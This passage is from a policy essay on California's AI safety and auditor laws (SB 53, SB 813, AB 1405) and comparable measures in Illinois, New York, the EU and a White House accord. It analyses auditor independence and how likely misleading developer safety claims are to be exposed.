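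Without such an exception, every honest mistake could be an offence, and developers would have good reason to say as little as possible. But the exception probably also protects much of the motivated judgement that makes safety claims unreliable. The reasonableness requirement helps a little, because a developer that avoided looking for problems would struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable.

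Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception when they amended the bill. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model is subject to the ban on misleading statements, but the Act sets no fine if it breaks the ban.

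Suppose a company gains $100 million by releasing a model a month early, and the release depends on a safety statement the company knows is false. If it were certain to be exposed, it would face a $1 million fine, or 1% of the gain. With a one-in-twenty chance of exposure, the expected fine would be $50,000. The fine is not the only deterrent, because a court finding that the company had misled the public could cost it far more in lost customers and other lawsuits.

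SB 53 probably does more by protecting whistleblowers. Employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the Act, including its ban on misleading statements. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. California's general whistleblower protections still apply to other employees.

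A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who suspects that a published summary was misleading can then compare it with the unredacted version.

### Registering the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as *independent verification organizations*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their work.

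Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating organizations. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire a designated organization or undergo an audit. A developer that wants to hire one may choose which one and pay it market rates, but no payment may depend on the result.

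That rule stops the crudest form of bribery, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring someone else the next year, as the credit rating agencies' clients could.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but it may not include a test that only measures what a model can do, such as an attempt to get instructions for making a virus.

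Registered auditors may not check their own work or have an interest in the client that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the client during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

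The auditor's report must cover the scope and results of the audit, the evidence for those results and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that nobody assessed and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law. This is close to the honest wording that accountants use, because the auditor vouches for the work and lists what is missing from it.

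But the auditor gives this report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Neither law gives auditors a right of access, so a developer can refuse access and receive a private report noting the refusal. If the developer then advertised the favourable results and left out the gaps, the advertisement might be a misleading statement under SB 53, but the attorney general would have to find out about the gaps to enforce the law.

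The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Under SB 813, the agency must consider misrepresentations in audit reports when it writes its procedures for suspending a designation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of AB 1405 expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final text omits that sentence, though an auditor who invented results could hardly meet the duty to document the basis for them.

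Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. Anyone can file a complaint through the agency's website. These rules should help expose audits that never took place or that skipped half the planned work.

### What an audit is worth in court

The early version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward for certification. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a private body would have certified models as safe enough. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was *rebuttable*, meaning the injured person could try to prove the opposite, but the developer would have held most of the evidence.

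The enacted law contains no such presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury the audit as evidence that it took care, and the plaintiff can point out what the auditor didn't examine.

Removing the presumption also gave developers much less reason to shop for a lenient certifier. If a certificate would have cut a developer's expected legal costs by $50 million, an auditor who refused to sign would have cost the developer that amount, in addition to any delay in releasing the model. But fewer developers will volunteer for an audit if they gain less from it.

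### Illinois, New York and Europe

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If the published results include the auditors' caveats, the Illinois law will probably expose more overstatement than California's two auditing laws. Virginia, the third state in that article, has so far only told a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

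New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state could sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders test their models for severe risks. A company can skip this testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Companies choose their own evaluators and propose their own limits on acceptable risk.

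The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for negligent as well as intentional failures, including giving misleading information when the Commission requests it. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine of that size could change a company's decision even if the chance of being caught were low.

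### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has no penalties. National Law Review describes four layers of control in the one-page document. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls operate as intended. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

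An outside auditor could truthfully attest to most of this. Testers can stage incidents to check whether a monitoring system raises an alarm when it should, at least for the kinds of incident they think of. The accord does not require the auditor to say that the risk is negligible.

The accord also leaves out nearly everything that would make the audit credible. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no standards for their independence or methods, and no duty to publish their findings. The companies choose their own auditors and have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so for now the companies being audited would help decide what counts as a good audit.

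The accord does have some legal effect, though. If a developer falsely told the public that an outside auditor had found its controls working, that would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 already bans such statements when they are materially misleading, whatever document prompted them.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had heard much the same from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

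This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any particular report is biased. METR has published reviews that disagree with Anthropic on important points, and publicly acknowledging the pressure also shows some independence. But outsiders can't see which sentences an evaluator decided to leave out, or which evaluators a company stopped inviting.

Evaluators also face pressure because they depend on developers for access. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's models, staff and internal documents, and may have no other way to study the newest systems. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then no longer rely on fees from the developers they evaluate, but those developers would still control access.

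In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. The signers also suggest that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. With several groups, outsiders would notice if a company dropped its most critical evaluator or if one report was much more timid than the others.

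Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, points out that a company tends to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Evaluators who now work with willing companies could lose some of that cooperation. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that volunteer for tests to reassure the public but don't want to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both concerns may be valid, but for different companies.

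The field is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. These moves aren't improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology. But rules about financial interests won't cover every friendship or hope of a future job.

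### The dispute over private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the main case for private verifiers in 2023. Governments are short of technical staff and slow to change their rules, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggested that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and any that failed to deliver the outcomes would lose their licence.

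Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues for a similar system that developers could choose to join in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. He thinks independent verifiers could keep the technical facts separate from political decisions about what to do with them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill.

Scholl thinks facts have no such protection from politics. Vaccines are safe, he writes, but they have still become a political issue. His larger objection is that verifiers who compete for clients will do the minimum the government demands, as quickly and cheaply as possible. The state could assign verifiers to developers at random, but Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. Under the Hadfield and Clark plan, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties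 on a developer without giving up its income from that client. Scholl notes that Freedman's version lacks this feature.

The two sides draw different lessons from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and then collapsed. The Transparency Coalition, which supports independent auditing, cites the firm as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients left, but replies that governments have since chosen not to let large accounting firms fail, because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

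The case for a market depends on the government being able to tell whether a verifier delivered the required outcome. If that outcome is that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks from a secret test set succeed, an agency can run the attacks and withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients keep failing. But the agency can't tell a good verifier from a lenient one when the required outcome is a negligible risk of catastrophe. Scholl's criticism is therefore strongest for the most important thresholds, where the threat of losing a licence is weak and clients can compare verifiers only on price and speed.

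Verifiers can still compete under random assignment. Suppose the state gives three verifiers the same set of test models with ten hidden dangerous skills, and they find nine, six and three of them. The state could give the first verifier half of the next year's assignments, the second a third, and the last a sixth. The verifiers would then compete on finding dangers, and no developer could choose the weakest one. Gujarat similarly paid its auditors for accuracy. Competing on even an imperfect score of this kind is better than competing to satisfy developers.

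### Proposals at the end of 2026

California may move towards assigning auditors to AI developers. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations drawn up with four outside experts, including Hadfield. Random Lengths News reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers.

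The last point is only something to consider, though it would change the incentives more than any other recommendation about auditors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention auditors.

The experts also recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and giving developers 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. They suggest a surcharge on audit fees to pay for a public computing service. Taxing audits seems strange, because a developer that has to buy one could reduce the surcharge by buying a smaller audit, unless the state also sets how much work an audit must include.

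Congress could block some of this. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put testing requirements into federal law. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found no revised bill text a week later. Lieu was drafting a separate testing and auditing bill, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

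Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an "imminent enumerated risk". Only a federal judge could stop a model, and only if the department requested it and there was a foreseeable, near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

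The 72-hour duty is a good idea, because it would keep clients from suppressing an evaluator's most serious findings. But it would rarely expose an overstated claim. A developer that calls a risk "negligible" when the evidence supports only "probably low" has not created an imminent danger, so the evaluator would have nothing to report. The power to stop a model also requires stronger evidence of danger than anyone may have when a threshold cannot be verified. A company that would be subject to the rules wrote the draft, which would override some state laws on outside evaluation. If the draft replaced Illinois's audit mandate with a weaker one, fewer false claims might come to light.

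### Which designs would expose more

Critics, rival evaluators and employees who know the facts can read a published report. Publication is most useful if it covers every audit a developer commissions. In the earlier example of five certifiers with a 20% error rate, a developer that published only its most favourable report had a 67% chance of getting a pass for an unsafe system. If it had to publish all five, the chance that every one was a pass would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Shared blind spots would raise that figure, but each extra audit would add a chance of exposing the system as unsafe.

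Having the state assign auditors prevents this kind of shopping without requiring five audits. It works best when the law also gives the auditor access, since otherwise the developer can still choose what the auditor sees. AB 1405's list of access gaps would be a useful fallback if it went to the state as well as the client.

Higher fines matter less than they seem to when exposure is rare, unless they reach the European scale. More routes to exposure would do more. Suppose that insiders would report a false claim about testing 10% of the time, and that readers of a published report would spot it 10% of the time. Suppose also that a state agency repeats one audit in five and catches 80% of the false claims it checks, which adds another 16%. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the claim is

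1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.84) ≈ 32%.

In the decision model, a 10% chance of exposure was enough to deter a developer from knowingly lying about its tests. California already protects many of the insiders who could expose such lies, but it has no general requirement to publish audits and no programme for repeating them.

None of the three routes would do much about a sincere statement that the risk is negligible. A legislature could require every safety claim to come with the evidence behind it and the strongest conclusion that evidence supports. A developer that called the risk "negligible" without including these would then break the rule, and nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. California's attorney general might already be able to make a similar argument, that the word implies evidence the developer doesn't have. The developer would answer that it spoke in good faith and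 that its belief was reasonable, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.
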